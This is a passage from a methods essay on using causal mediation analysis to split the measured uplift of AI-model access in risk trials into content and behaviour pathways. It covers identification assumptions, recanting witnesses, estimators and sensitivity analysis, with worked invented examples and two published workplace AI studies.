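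Researchers could reverse the specification and make answer quality the mediator. Experts blinded to group assignment would grade the instructions each participant had gathered, from any source, before beginning the task. This can be measured in both groups, since people with only the internet gather instructions too. Y(1, M(0)) would become the outcome for someone who has the model but gathers instructions only as good as those they would have found without it. The indirect effect would then be the content pathway, leaving behaviour as the direct effect.

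Some overlap would remain, because better prompts bring better answers and part of the benefit of good prompting would count as content. Random errors in the grades would usually make content look less important, while random errors in recording persistence make it look more important. If random error were the only problem and the pathways did not interact, the true content pathway would usually lie between the two estimates. An uplift trial could report both estimates, and a wide gap between them would be a good reason not to rely on either.

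### Expectations

Some participants may make extra attempts simply because they expect the model to help. There is a good case for including these attempts in the behaviour pathway, since a real attacker would also know they had a model, and their confidence would be part of the risk.

Volunteers who hoped to use AI but were assigned to the internet group may try less hard, which would lower M(0) and enlarge the behaviour pathway. People who have no model outside a trial have not just been randomly denied one. The disappointment comes from the trial itself, so it is better to treat it as a nuisance, even if the access group's confidence counts as a real effect.

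*How do psychological treatments work?* recommends studying mediators in trials with a comparison treatment or control condition, partly because this can help rule out a general effect of receiving treatment, such as expectancy, that looks like mediation. An internet-only group is a weak control for this purpose because its members know they are not getting the AI. Paskov and colleagues mention blinding the assessors as a partial remedy. This protects against bias in the grading, but participants' knowledge of their group could still affect how hard they try.

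After assignment but before anyone uses the model, researchers could at least ask participants how likely they think they are to succeed. Without this measure, it is easy to mistake some effects of expectation for the value of the model's information. For example, if confidence makes people work more carefully and M records only persistence, the benefit of that care will appear in the direct effect.

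### A goal set by the trial

Trials assign participants a task, so they can measure whether access makes people start it, but not whether access makes anyone decide to attempt harm in the first place. Outside a trial, access to a model might convince someone that a project they had dismissed as hopeless was feasible, while refusals or a fear of monitoring might deter others. Either would be a change in behaviour caused by access, but a trial prevents these changes by giving everyone the goal.

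The omission could be large. In the invented trial, access raises success from 15% to 38%. If the same number of people attempted the harm with and without access, successes would rise about 2.5-fold. If access also doubled the number of people who tried, and the newcomers were equally capable, successes would rise about fivefold. The trial would show an uplift of 23 percentage points in both cases.

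Incentives can also affect the routes that a trial does measure. If researchers pay people to stay for the full period, some in both groups will continue when they would otherwise have given up, leaving the model less room to increase persistence. Paying for success may imitate an attacker's motivation better, but Paskov and colleagues note that it can also give the control group a reason to cheat. If someone in the internet group secretly uses a model, we no longer observe M(0) for that person.

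### When the system acts for the user

So far the model has supplied answers and a person has acted on them. An AI agent can carry out steps itself, such as searching, running code and retrying after a failure. Suppose a participant in a cyber trial gives an agent one instruction and the agent makes forty attempts. Without the agent, the participant would have made three.

If M counts only the person's attempts, the agent's retries belong to the direct effect. It would then be wrong to call the direct effect a content effect, because the participant may have learned nothing. If M counts attempts by either of them, Y(1, M(0)) is the outcome when the agent stops after as many attempts as the participant would have made without AI, for example three. The indirect effect then measures the value of letting the agent run longer, so it is a poor measure of the user's persistence.

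Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues distinguish a change in a person from the presence or absence of a useful tool. They also cite the extended-mind thesis, the philosophical view that an external resource can, under some conditions, be part of a person's thinking. On that view, the person and the agent might count as a single actor, with no clear line between information and behaviour.

The distinction between the person and the tool is more useful for choosing safeguards. A developer can limit how long an agent runs or which actions it may take, and these limits differ from withholding facts or discouraging a user. Researchers should therefore record what the system does separately from the information it gives and from what the user does. This separation matters less for laboratory tasks that participants must carry out by hand. If an agent can complete a cyber task after one instruction, there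 may be almost no user behaviour left to serve as a mediator.

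## The assumptions that identify the split, and how they fail

We could split the invented trial's uplift of 23 points into 11 for content and 12 for behaviour only because we took its success rates to be causal. In a real trial, people who persist may differ in other ways from those who give up. To estimate Y(1, M(0)) from a real trial, researchers need assumptions that connect it to averages they can calculate from the data. Assumptions identify an effect if, together with unlimited data, they would give its exact value. A larger trial makes an estimate more precise, but it does not remove any error caused by a false assumption.

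Nguyen, Schmid and colleagues (2022), in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis*, work out which assumptions are needed to identify each kind of effect. The natural effects need the six below. C stands for participants' characteristics before randomisation, and ⊥ means "is independent of".

| Assumption | In symbols | Does randomising access secure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | M = M(a) if A = a; Y = Y(a, m) if A = a and M = m; Y(1, M(0)) = Y(1, m) if M(0) = m | No |
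| Positivity | 0 < P(A = 1) < 1 at every C; at every C, each m that occurs without access also occurs with it | Only the part about A |
| No confounding of access and outcome | Y(a, m) ⊥ A, given C | Yes |
| No confounding of access and mediator | M(a) ⊥ A, given C | Yes |
| No unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding | Y(1, m) ⊥ M, given C and A = 1 | No |
| Cross-world independence | Y(1, m) ⊥ M(0), given C | No |

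Consistency connects potential values to recorded ones. If Ana has the model and keeps attempting the task, her recorded result is Y(1, 1). Consistency fails if people with the model pass its answers on to the internet group. It also fails if the result depends on why someone persists. Someone who persists because a model encouraged them may do worse than someone who persists by temperament, in which case Y(1, 1) has no single value.

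Positivity fails when the data have certain gaps. If experienced participants sometimes give up when they lack the model but never when they have it, the data can't show how experienced people with the model do after giving up, and Y(1, M(0)) depends on that outcome. Researchers can check for such gaps. Positivity is also another reason not to use prompting as the mediator, because the estimate would rely entirely on the few people who have the model but never prompt it.

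Randomising access satisfies both assumptions about confounding of A, but it does not randomise persistence. The split also assumes that, among people with access and the same C, those who persist and those who give up would have the same prospects if they persisted to the same degree.

Cross-world independence requires that, among people with the same C, whether someone would persist with only the internet is unrelated to how well they would do with the model at a given level of persistence. This assumption is much harder to check because we never observe both for the same participant.

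### Deriving the mediation formula

The mediation formula, which Pearl derived in 2001, turns these assumptions into an estimate. The steps below apply within a group of people who share the same C, and each sum runs over the mediator's possible values m.

1. Split the average by what people would do without access. This uses only the rules of probability:
 E[Y(1, M(0))] = Σ E[Y(1, M(0)) | M(0) = m] × P(M(0) = m)

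2. For people with M(0) = m, replace Y(1, M(0)) with Y(1, m), by **consistency**:
 = Σ E[Y(1, m) | M(0) = m] × P(M(0) = m)

3. Drop the condition on M(0), by **cross-world independence**:
 = Σ E[Y(1, m)] × P(M(0) = m)

4. Take the first term from the group with access and the second from the group without it, because **access is unconfounded** with the outcome and the mediator:
 = Σ E[Y(1, m) | A = 1] × P(M(0) = m | A = 0)

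5. Restrict the first term to people who in fact had M = m, by **no unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding**. **Positivity** ensures that there are such people:
 = Σ E[Y(1, m) | A = 1, M = m] × P(M(0) = m | A = 0)

6. Replace the potential values with recorded ones, again by **consistency**:
 = Σ E[Y | A = 1, M = m] × P(M = m | A = 0)

Averaging the result over the values of C gives E[Y(1, M(0))] for the whole trial. The NDE is this value minus the control group's average outcome, and the NIE is the access group's average outcome minus this value. Step 5 involves only people with access, so researchers who use this decomposition need to rule out mediator-outcome confounding only in the access group. If they used Y(0, M(1)) instead, they would need to rule it out only in the control group.

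The earlier calculation that gave 0.26 used this formula without any C, and it treated the success rates as causal in place of steps 3 and 5.

### When persistence only looks useful

Suppose persistence has no effect on success. Half of the participants are diligent, a trait we call U, and diligent people persist more and succeed more often.

| | Persist without access | Persist with access | Succeed without access | Succeed with access |
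|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not diligent (U = 0) | 20% | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Diligent (U = 1) | 60% | 90% | 25% | 56% |

On average, persistence rises from 40% to 70% and success from 15% to 38%, as in the first invented trial. But success depends only on access and diligence, so changing persistence would not affect it. The true NIE is therefore zero, and the NDE is the full 23 percentage points.

Researchers who did not measure diligence would mistake its effect for an effect of persistence. Among people with access, 64% of those who persist are diligent, compared with 17% of those who give up. The success rates in these two groups are therefore 43.1% and 26.0%, so persisting appears to add 17 points. The mediation formula gives 0.60 × 0.260 + 0.40 × 0.431 = 0.329, which implies an NDE of 0.179 and an NIE of 0.051. The researchers would attribute 22% of the uplift to persistence, although it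 contributed none.

If the researchers had measured diligence before the trial, they could have included it in C. Within each level of diligence, people with access succeed equally often whether they persist or give up, so the formula would give an indirect effect of zero.

This error inflates the estimate of the behaviour pathway, while random mistakes in recording persistence shrink it. A study may well have both problems, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

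Diligence is only one candidate. Researchers planning an uplift trial could consider at least these:

| Possible confounder | How to measure it before the trial |
|---|---|
| Diligence | A questionnaire, or effort on an unrelated dull task |
| Technical knowledge | A written test |
| Practical skill | A short practical test |
| Skill with AI | A prompt-writing test |
| Free time | A question at recruitment, though the answer may change |
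| Interest in the task | A question before assignment, though people may not yet know |
| Illness during the trial | Not possible, but staff can record it as it happens |
| An early success or setback | Not possible, and access may affect it |

The timing of the questionnaires matters because, after eight weeks with a model, people may describe their diligence according to how those weeks went. According to Nguyen and colleagues, a confounder can belong in C even if it arises after assignment, as long as the treatment does not influence it. In an uplift trial, illness probably meets this condition, but an early setback probably does not, because better information makes setbacks less likely.

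### What users learn from the answers

Early results are one confounder that access itself changes. A more important one is what a participant has learned from the answers so far, which we call L. Someone who understands the task is more willing to continue and more likely to succeed at any given level of persistence. Participants use the model to gain this understanding, so the problem will arise in almost any uplift trial.

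Steen and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Graphical models for mediation analysis*, discuss a close parallel, a job training trial that invited 1,249 unemployed people to workshops and sent another 552 a booklet of tips. The researchers wanted to know whether the workshops reduced depression by helping people find work (the mediator). But workshops may also increase people's confidence in their own abilities (L), which can both help them find a job and improve their mental health directly.

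It might seem that researchers could simply measure L and adjust for it, as they would for diligence. To see why this fails, we can write out the nested outcome with learning included:

Y(1, M(0)) = Y(1, L(1), M(0, L(0))).

To determine Ana's result, we must suppose that she learned what she would with the model, L(1), but persisted as she would have if she had learned only from the internet, L(0). The average of this outcome depends on the joint distribution of L(0) and L(1), and we never observe both in the same participant.

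Suppose, for example, that people succeed if they grasp one key point and keep attempting the task, and fail otherwise. Of those who grasp the point, 80% keep attempting; of those who don't, 20% do. These shares are the same with and without access to the model. Without access, 40 people in 100 grasp the point, so 32 succeed. With access, 60 grasp it and 48 succeed, an uplift of 16 points. The two populations below both fit these facts.

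| Of 100 people | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp the point with or without the model | 40 | 20 |
| Grasp it only with the model | 20 | 40 |
| Grasp it only without the model | 0 | 20 |
| Never grasp it | 40 | 20 |
| **Natural direct effect** | **4 points** | **−8 points** |
| **Natural indirect effect** | **12 points** | **24 points** |

If everyone in population 1 had the model but persisted as they would without it, the 40 who grasp the point either way would still persist 80% of the time and produce 32 successes. The 20 who grasp it only with the model would persist 20% of the time and produce 4. The total would be 36 successes, 4 more than without access. The same calculation for population 2 gives 16 + 8 = 24, which is 8 fewer than without access. Population 2 includes people whom the model misleads, which could easily happen if the model sometimes gives wrong advice.

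The two populations would produce identical results in any trial, even one that assigned learning and persistence as well as access. They differ only in which people learn under which condition, yet the direct effect is positive in one and negative in the other.

Even when researchers measure L, they get wrong answers if they omit it from the analysis or adjust for it as an ordinary covariate. If they omit it, the mediation formula gives a direct effect of 5.7 points and an indirect effect of 10.3 in both populations. Adjusting for it means comparing people who have learned the same amount, which makes both estimates zero because access in this example affects the outcome only through learning. *Inverse probability weighting-based mediation analysis for microbiome data* describes the same problem in a medical study, where omitting such a variable leaves confounding in place and conditioning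 on it is also problematic.

Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, proved the general result by a similar method. They constructed two causal models that give the same results for every possible experiment but different values for an effect that runs along only some of the routes from treatment to outcome. This problem arises when a variable that the treatment changes lies both on a route researchers want to keep open and on one they want to block. Avin and colleagues call this variable a recanting witness, because it has to take the value it would have with treatment along one route and without treatment along the other.

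An example with AZT, a drug for AIDS, illustrates the criterion. In the example, AZT can cause pneumonia, which patients treat with antibiotics, and headaches, which they treat with painkillers. Pneumonia also affects survival directly, while headaches affect it only through the painkillers. Researchers can therefore find out how AZT would affect survival if patients took painkillers as they would without AZT, but they cannot answer the same question about antibiotics. For uplift, this means that a consequence of access does not prevent researchers from identifying the split if it influences success only by changing persistence. A model's encouragement might meet this condition, but what the model teaches does not, because it also affects success directly.

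*Causal mediation approaches for understanding pathways to inequalities and policy entry points* notes that health inequalities research rarely meets the requirement that the exposure not cause a mediator-outcome confounder, because people's social and economic circumstances affect almost every aspect of life. A similar problem arises when someone consults a model at every step of a task, since access to the model can affect almost everything that happens afterwards.

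### Ways around the problem, and what they cost

Researchers could treat learning and persistence together as the mediator, so that learning would no longer be a confounder. In both populations above, the joint indirect effect is the full 16 points, and the data can identify it. But most of what people learn from a model is information it gave them, so the indirect effect would now include some of the effect of content. A developer could not conclude from it that a filter would leave the uplift in place. The direct effect would cover only information that helps people without teaching them anything, such as instructions they copy without understanding.

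A partial split remains possible. Following *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026), we can divide the total effect among four routes: directly to success, through learning but not persistence, through persistence but not learning, and through both. Under the cross-world assumptions of Pearl's causal model, data on L identify the effects along the direct route and the route through persistence but not learning. They identify only the sum of the effects along the two routes through learning. In both populations above, the analysis would correctly attribute all 16 points to routes through learning but could not determine how much of this depended on persistence.

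The effect through persistence alone could still be useful to a developer, because it covers changes in effort that do not come from better understanding, such as those due to encouragement. It is narrower than the NIE, which also includes persistence that results from learning. Identifying it usually requires researchers to measure L well, and a short comprehension quiz would measure it imperfectly. *Proximal Path-Specific Inference* (2026) and *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) develop methods for cases with hidden variables. Even with L measured, the standard identification argument relies on cross-world independence.

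Researchers could also measure the mediator before participants have learned much. Nguyen and colleagues imagine a programme for people with bipolar disorder and a chronic illness. If the mediator is how well patients manage their symptoms at three months, Nguyen and colleagues see no important confounder that the programme could have caused. If it is how effectively patients use medical care at twelve months, symptom management becomes such a confounder. In an uplift trial, whether people start the task on the first day would be less prone to this problem than how long they persist over eight weeks. But early measures capture less of the behaviour pathway, and someone can learn enough from even a first answer to change their plans.

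Stronger assumptions about learning can also restore identification. Andrews and Didelez (2020), in *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, show that the natural effects are identified if all relationships are linear and access changes L by the same amount for everyone. They also describe a weaker condition, that people keep the same rank in both worlds, so whoever would learn most with only the internet would also learn most with the model. Both conditions are hard to believe here, because a model may help weak searchers most and mislead some people who would have managed well with a textbook, which would change the ranking.

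### Confounding that appears only across worlds

Andrews and Didelez show that cross-world independence can fail even when access does not cause any mediator-outcome confounder, which is the condition many researchers use to justify it. In their example, the treatment is knee replacement surgery, the mediator is walking speed and the outcome is quality of life. A hypothetical gene damages knee joints in later life and also impairs healing. Without surgery, people with the gene walk more slowly. With surgery, the gene no longer affects walking speed because the joint is artificial, but people with the gene have worse scars, which lower their quality of life.

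The gene therefore affects the mediator only in people who do not have surgery, and affects the outcome at a given walking speed only in people who do. It does not confound the relationship between mediator and outcome within either group, but M(0) and Y(1, m) both depend on it, so cross-world independence fails. This argument holds only if scars do not slow people down, since otherwise scarring would be an ordinary treatment-induced confounder.

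Something similar could happen in an uplift trial. Suppose half of the participants learn best by asking questions. With only the internet, they have nobody to ask, and 20% of them persist, compared with 60% of the others. With the model, 70% of each group persist, but 60% of the questioners who persist succeed, compared with 40% of the others who persist. Every other success rate is the same for both groups and matches the rate in the first invented trial.

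The trial's records would then exactly match those of the first invented trial, and the mediation formula would again give 11 points for content and 12 for behaviour. But the true average of Y(1, M(0)) is 0.24 overall, with 0.20 for the questioners and 0.28 for the others, so the direct effect is 9 points and the indirect effect is 14. The formula is wrong because it doesn't account for the fact that the people who gain most from the model are the ones who would have given up without it. Researchers could have corrected the error if they had asked about learning style beforehand.

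Andrews and Didelez calculated the size of this bias for 327,680 combinations of values in the knee example. With a yes-or-no outcome, the formula missed the true effects by up to 4 percentage points, which in one case was a relative difference of almost 70%. With a continuous outcome, the error reached about three times the standard deviation of the outcome's random variation. These errors depend on the assumed values and were largest when treatment, mediator and gene interacted strongly.

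### The dispute over an untestable assumption

Statisticians disagree about whether it is reasonable to assume cross-world independence. Pearl describes each variable by an equation with its own background causes and, in the basic version, takes the background causes of different variables to be independent. The same background causes operate whether or not a person is treated. If no variable confounds the mediator and the outcome, cross-world independence follows. Steen and Vansteelandt think this shows how restrictive the model is, because the model includes independence assumptions that no randomised experiment could verify.

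*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) uses a weaker model, which assumes independence only among values that could occur together under one assignment. The same diagram can represent both models, but step 3 of the derivation is valid only in Pearl's. In the weaker model, the data determine only a range for the natural direct effect.

Robins and colleagues explain the difference using an experiment that researchers could run, in which they assign both access and persistence at random to make four groups. If diligence were confounding the original trial, this experiment would reveal it, because 38% of people with access would succeed whether the researchers made them persist or give up, whereas the original trial recorded 43% and 26%. With the questioners, the four groups would reproduce the recorded rates exactly, so the researchers would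 find no sign of a problem.

Testing cross-world independence directly would require each person to go through both conditions. Ana would do the task without the model while researchers recorded how long she persisted. She would then do it again with the model, and they would make her persist for the same length of time. This works only if the first attempt doesn't affect the second, but in an uplift trial it would, because Ana would remember what she had learned.

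Defenders of Pearl's model argue that it is hard to think of a realistic process where the testable assumptions hold but the cross-world one fails. Robins and colleagues answer with a hypothetical study of ivermectin, a drug for river blindness. People in a randomised trial receive the drug or a placebo and can visit a clinic that treats a harmful side effect. People outside the trial choose whether to take the drug and have no clinic. Willingness to accept treatment affects who takes the drug outside the trial and who benefits from the clinic inside it, but never both in the same setting. As in the knee example, the mediation formula gives the wrong answer, and no experiment on the recorded variables would reveal the error.

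In the 2001 article, Pearl already accepts that standard experiments cannot generally estimate the natural direct effect, but defends the effect as the answer to practical questions. In the earlier aspirin example, the natural direct effect would show whether the drug still worked if the manufacturer removed the headaches that make patients take aspirin. Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Statistics*, also point out that causal inference in general relies on untestable assumptions and knowledge of the subject. This is fair, but the assumptions differ in kind, because researchers who doubt that they have measured every mediator-outcome confounder can design an experiment to find out, even if they never run it.

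Cross-world independence has some value despite the objection. Robins and colleagues concede that a four-group experiment with no sign of confounding would probably make a reasonable person more confident in it. Andrews and Didelez accept the criticisms but still consider mediation analysis useful if researchers defend the assumption separately and look for variables like the gene. Learning is the more pressing concern for uplift trials because it prevents identification in both Pearl's model and the weaker one. The dispute would matter most if researchers measured the mediator before much learning had occurred.

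Andrews and Didelez note that researchers can complete the derivation without cross-world independence if each person's treatment effect is the same at every level of the mediator. In an uplift trial, the model would have to help Ana equally whether she persisted or gave up. The interaction in the first invented trial violates this assumption, and it would probably fail in a real trial too, because a model's advice is likely to be worth more to someone who keeps trying.

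Robins and colleagues draw a different lesson from examples like Pearl's. They consider a cigarette without nicotine, and assume that nicotine raises the risk of a heart attack only through blood pressure and that the other ingredients do not affect blood pressure. The natural direct effect then predicts what would happen if smokers switched to the new cigarette. Once it was on sale, a trial could check the prediction by changing the treatment, without controlling anyone's blood pressure. The equivalent for uplift would be a model that supplies the same information without encouraging or coaching its users, which a developer could build and test.

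## Estimation, sensitivity analysis and bounds

In the invented persistence trial, the mediation formula took one line of arithmetic. Real trials have several baseline characteristics, mediators that take many values, and few participants with each combination, so researchers have to fit statistical models. The choice of model can considerably change the split between direct and indirect effects, even if every identifying assumption holds.

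### Multiplying regression coefficients

The traditional method, which the psychologists Baron and Kenny popularised in 1986, uses two linear regressions:

M = α₂ + β₂A + error

Y = α₃ + β₃A + γM + error

Here β₂ is the effect of access on the mediator, and γ is the effect of the mediator on the outcome with access held fixed. Their product, β₂γ, estimates the indirect effect, and β₃ estimates the direct effect. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010) proved in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* that the product equals the natural indirect effect if neither access nor the mediator is confounded and the indirect effect is the same with and without access. Baron and Kenny's first step, checking for a total effect, is unnecessary because an indirect effect can exist even when an opposing direct effect makes the total effect zero.

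With two groups of equal size, the regressions for the invented trial give β₂ = 0.30 and γ = 0.32, so the estimated indirect effect is 9.6 percentage points. The true indirect effect is 12 points with access and 7.5 without. The estimate falls between them because persisting adds 40 points to the success rate with access and 25 without, but the regression fits a single γ to both groups.

Adding a term κAM to the outcome regression solves this problem. In the invented trial, γ becomes 0.25, κ is 0.15 and β₃ is 0.05. The NIE is then β₂(γ + κ) = 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12, and the NDE is β₃ + κα₂ = 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.11. According to the Stata manual page *mediate intro*, the traditional and causal methods give the same results when both models are linear and there is no interaction.

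Yes-or-no outcomes cause a different problem, because researchers usually analyse them with logistic regression, whose coefficients are changes in the logarithm of the odds. In the invented trial, the coefficient is 1.25 for the effect of access on persistence and 2.20 for the effect of persistence on success among people with access. Their product is 2.75, which, read as a log odds ratio, would mean that the behaviour pathway multiplies the odds of success by about 16. The pathway actually raises success from 26% to 38%, which multiplies the odds by 1.74. Imai, Keele and Tingley (2010), in *A General Approach to Causal Mediation Analysis*, list the difficulty of extending the regression approach to nonlinear models as one of its three main faults.

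### Simulating the outcome nobody observes

Imai, Keele and Tingley proposed an alternative that predicts outcomes instead of combining coefficients, so it works with many kinds of model. For an uplift trial, the steps are:

1. Fit a mediator model, which predicts M from A and C, and an outcome model, which predicts Y from A, M and C. Include the interaction between A and M.
2. For each participant in either group, use the mediator model to find the distribution of M without access, and draw a value from it at random. Do the same for M with access.
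3. Use the outcome model to predict the participant's result with access at each drawn value. These predictions stand in for Y(1, M(0)) and Y(1, M(1)). Also predict the result without access at the value drawn for M(0), which stands in for Y(0, M(0)).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, then average over draws and participants. The differences between the averages estimate the NDE and the NIE.
5. Resample the participants with replacement and repeat steps 1 to 4, perhaps 1,000 times. The spread of the results gives a confidence interval.

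Drawing mediator values matters because the outcome at the average mediator value can differ from the average outcome. Suppose each attempt has a 36% chance of success, and half the participants make one attempt while the other half make three. On average, 55% succeed, but 59% would if everyone made two attempts, the same average number.

Even when the assumptions are correct, small trials give unreliable confidence intervals. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto tested this on simulated data with a two-valued mediator. With 100 participants, about as many as in the median study that Paskov and colleagues' interviewees described, 95% intervals based only on the observed averages contained the true indirect effect 87% to 91% of the time. Intervals from correctly specified models contained it 93% to 94% of the time, but researchers cannot be sure that their models are correct.

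### Weighting and multiply robust estimators

Weighting does not require an outcome model. Researchers reweight the people who had access so that their behaviour matches the control group's. In the invented trial, 30% of people with access gave up, compared with 60% without it, so each person with access who gave up gets a weight of 0.60 / 0.30 = 2, and each who persisted gets a weight of 0.40 / 0.70 = 0.57. The weighted success rate is 0.30 × 2 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.57 × 0.50 = 0.26, the same value for Y(1, M(0)) as before. With baseline characteristics, researchers calculate the weights among people who have the same C.

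This weighting works badly when few people with access behave like the control group. If only 2% of those with access had given up, each person who gave up would have counted 30 times, and in a group of 100 the estimate would have depended heavily on two people.

*Multiply Robust Causal Mediation Analysis with Continuous Treatments* (Xu, Sani and colleagues, 2021) describes an estimator that combines prediction with weighting. For a treatment with two values, it uses models of the outcome, the mediator and the probability of treatment. With enough data, it gives the right answer even if one of the three is wrong, which is why statisticians call it multiply robust. Researchers who run an uplift trial set the probability of access themselves, so they need only one of the other two models to be right.

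The estimator starts with a prediction and corrects it using the recorded data. Suppose the mediator model predicts that 50% of people persist without access, when the true figure is 40%. The predicted average of Y(1, M(0)) is then 0.50 × 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.30. Applying the outcome model to the control group's recorded behaviour gives 0.26, so the estimator subtracts the difference of 0.04.

Suppose instead that the mediator model is right but the outcome model predicts 38% success for everyone with access. People who gave up succeeded 28 percentage points less often than predicted, and people who persisted succeeded 12 points more often. With the weights above, the errors average 0.60 × (−0.28) + 0.40 × 0.12 = −0.12, which lowers the estimate from 0.38 to 0.26.

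Xu and colleagues extend the method to continuous treatments, which would suit a trial that varied the hours of access. However, the estimator is robust only to errors in the statistical models. If unmeasured diligence affects both persistence and success, then simulation, weighting and the multiply robust estimator all converge to the same wrong value.

### Percentage points, ratios and rare outcomes

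Once researchers have average outcomes of 0.15, 0.26 and 0.38 for Y(0, M(0)), Y(1, M(0)) and Y(1, M(1)), they still have to choose a scale for reporting the effects.

| Scale | Total effect | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 23 | 11 | 12 |
| Risk ratio | 2.53 | 1.73 | 1.46 |
| Odds ratio | 3.47 | 1.99 | 1.74 |

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in percentage points and multiply to give it as risk ratios. Behaviour contributes slightly more than content in percentage points, but less as a ratio. The order of the split also matters less for ratios here. If we change behaviour before giving access, the indirect risk ratio is 1.50 instead of 1.46, while the indirect effect falls from 12 to 7.5 percentage points.

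Odds ratios are easy to misread as risk ratios. Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, report that a training session on working with AI increased the share of people who wrote a top-scoring document from 61.8% to 77.0%. This is a rise of 15.2 percentage points and a risk ratio of 1.25, but an odds ratio of 2.07.

The choice between points and ratios matters more when outcomes are rare. If every success rate in the invented trial were a hundredth as large, the total effect would be only 0.23 points, but the risk ratio would still be 2.53. The odds ratio would fall to 2.54, because odds and probabilities are almost equal when they are small. A developer might dismiss an increase of 0.23 points but be alarmed by a 2.5-fold increase, although both describe the same result. Reporting the three averages is therefore best, because readers can calculate either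 measure from them.

Rare outcomes also make the split harder to estimate. With 1,000 people in each group, we would expect only one or two successes without access and about four with it, too few to estimate how success depends on persistence. Researchers could use a more common outcome, such as completing an intermediate step, but the split would then apply to that step and might not hold for the whole task.

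### Two studies of AI assistance

Researchers have applied mediation analysis to AI assistance at work. Neither of the two studies described here had a group without AI, so they concern different ways of working with AI rather than uplift relative to internet access alone.

In *Personalized AI Scaffolds Synergistic Multi-Turn Collaboration in Creative Work*, Kelley, De Cremer and Riedl (2025) asked online workers to write a marketing campaign with an AI assistant. The 331 participants analysed had a generic assistant, one with their own profile, or one with somebody else's. A language model graded the campaigns from 1 to 10, and those written with the correctly personalised assistant scored 0.59 points higher than those written with the generic one. The researchers used simulation to estimate how much of this gain was mediated by what they called attention, reasoning and memory.

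| Mediator | What the researchers measured | Indirect effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Joint brainstorming, delegation, strategic guidance, complexity of the AI's replies | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Reasoning | Participants' later ratings of the AI's help and feedback, and related questions | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| Memory | Word count, completed sections and marketing terms in the campaign | 0.21 (p = 0.07) | 0.38 |

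The three indirect effects add up to 0.70, more than the total effect, so we cannot treat them as separate shares of it. A joint analysis estimated the indirect effect at 0.20.

The mediation analysis adjusted for the number of rounds of conversation, but not for marketing skill, writing ability or motivation. These are possible confounders because each could affect both how people work with an assistant and how well they write. People with the personalised assistant also sent about 2.3 fewer messages, so the treatment affected conversation length, and adjusting for it can remove part of the effect or introduce bias.

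The timing of the measurements is another weakness. The memory measures come from the finished campaign, so they reflect the outcome as much as a cause of it. Participants rated the assistant after the task, and those who were pleased with their campaign may have given the assistant more credit. Kelley and colleagues call the assumptions of causal mediation testable, but Imai, Keele and Yamamoto point out that researchers cannot directly test the assumption about the mediator, even in a randomised experiment.

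The field experiment by Farach and colleagues involved 388 employees of the retailer Gap, all with access to Microsoft Copilot. In the first task, pairs of employees wrote a one-page plan. Half of the pairs had to discuss the plan on a call and have Copilot write a draft from the transcript, while the others worked however they liked. The first group scored 4.96 points lower on a 22-point scale and wrote 454 words on average, compared with 740 for the others.

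The language model that graded the plans tended to score longer ones higher, so the researchers added a mediation analysis with word count as the mediator. They attributed 1.61 points of the loss, or 32.6% (95% interval 17.7% to 52.8%), to word count. In an appendix, they warn that the analysis assumes no unmeasured factor affects both word count and quality, and that this assumption is "strong and may not hold".

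The caveat is justified because motivation and subject knowledge could make a pair's plan both longer and better. The protocol also created a confounder. Of the 62 protocol pairs that produced a plan and reported how they had worked, 23 had been unable to meet at the same time. A pair that lost part of its 30 minutes to a failed call would probably have written a shorter and worse plan. Adjusting for this treatment-induced confounder, which is like learning in an uplift trial, would not identify the natural effects.

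Two features of the design weaken the analysis further. The comparison pairs worked in the morning and the protocol pairs in the afternoon, so time of day could explain some of the differences in length and quality. Also, 26 of the 97 protocol pairs produced no plan, compared with 4 of the 97 comparison pairs, so the mediation analysis used a selected group.

Even without these problems, the 32.6% would be hard to interpret, because a longer plan may both contain more good ideas and appeal to a grader that favours length. The corresponding figure for the second task, which people did alone after the training session, was 72.9%, but this percentage is unstable because the total effect was only 0.77 points and not statistically significant.

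### How strong would a confounder have to be?

If researchers suspect an unmeasured confounder, they can calculate how strong it would have to be to change their conclusion. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto represent its strength with ρ (rho), the correlation between the errors in the mediator and outcome regressions, which the usual analysis assumes is zero. When ρ is positive, for example because some people are more diligent, those who persist more than their group's average also succeed more often than access and persistence can explain.

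The data cannot reveal ρ, but for any assumed value the linear model without interaction gives the indirect effect:

β₂ × (σ₁/σ₂) × [r − ρ√((1 − r²)/(1 − ρ²))]

Here r is the correlation between outcome and mediator, and σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations, all computed after subtracting each group's averages. In the invented trial, r = 0.36, σ₁ = 0.43 and σ₂ = 0.47.

| Assumed ρ | Indirect effect |
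|---|---|
| −0.2 | 14.7 points |
| 0 | 9.6 points |
| 0.1 | 7.1 points |
| 0.2 | 4.5 points |
| 0.36 | 0 |

(The second row is the 9.6 points from the product of coefficients, because both calculations ignore the interaction. The linear model is only an approximation for yes-or-no variables, and there are versions of the method for probit models.)

Researchers need a comparison to judge whether 0.36 is large. A trait would produce a correlation of this size if, for example, it explained 36% of the remaining variation in both persistence and success. In the earlier example where persistence had no effect, diligence alone produced a ρ of about 0.14. Accounting for a trait that strong here would lower the estimated indirect effect from 9.6 points to about 6, so the original estimate would be too high but have the right sign.

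Imai and colleagues apply the method to an experiment in which 136 students watched a news report about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One version presented the rally as a question of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. The second version appeared to make students less tolerant of the Klan by making them care more about public order, an indirect effect of −0.51 on a seven-point scale.

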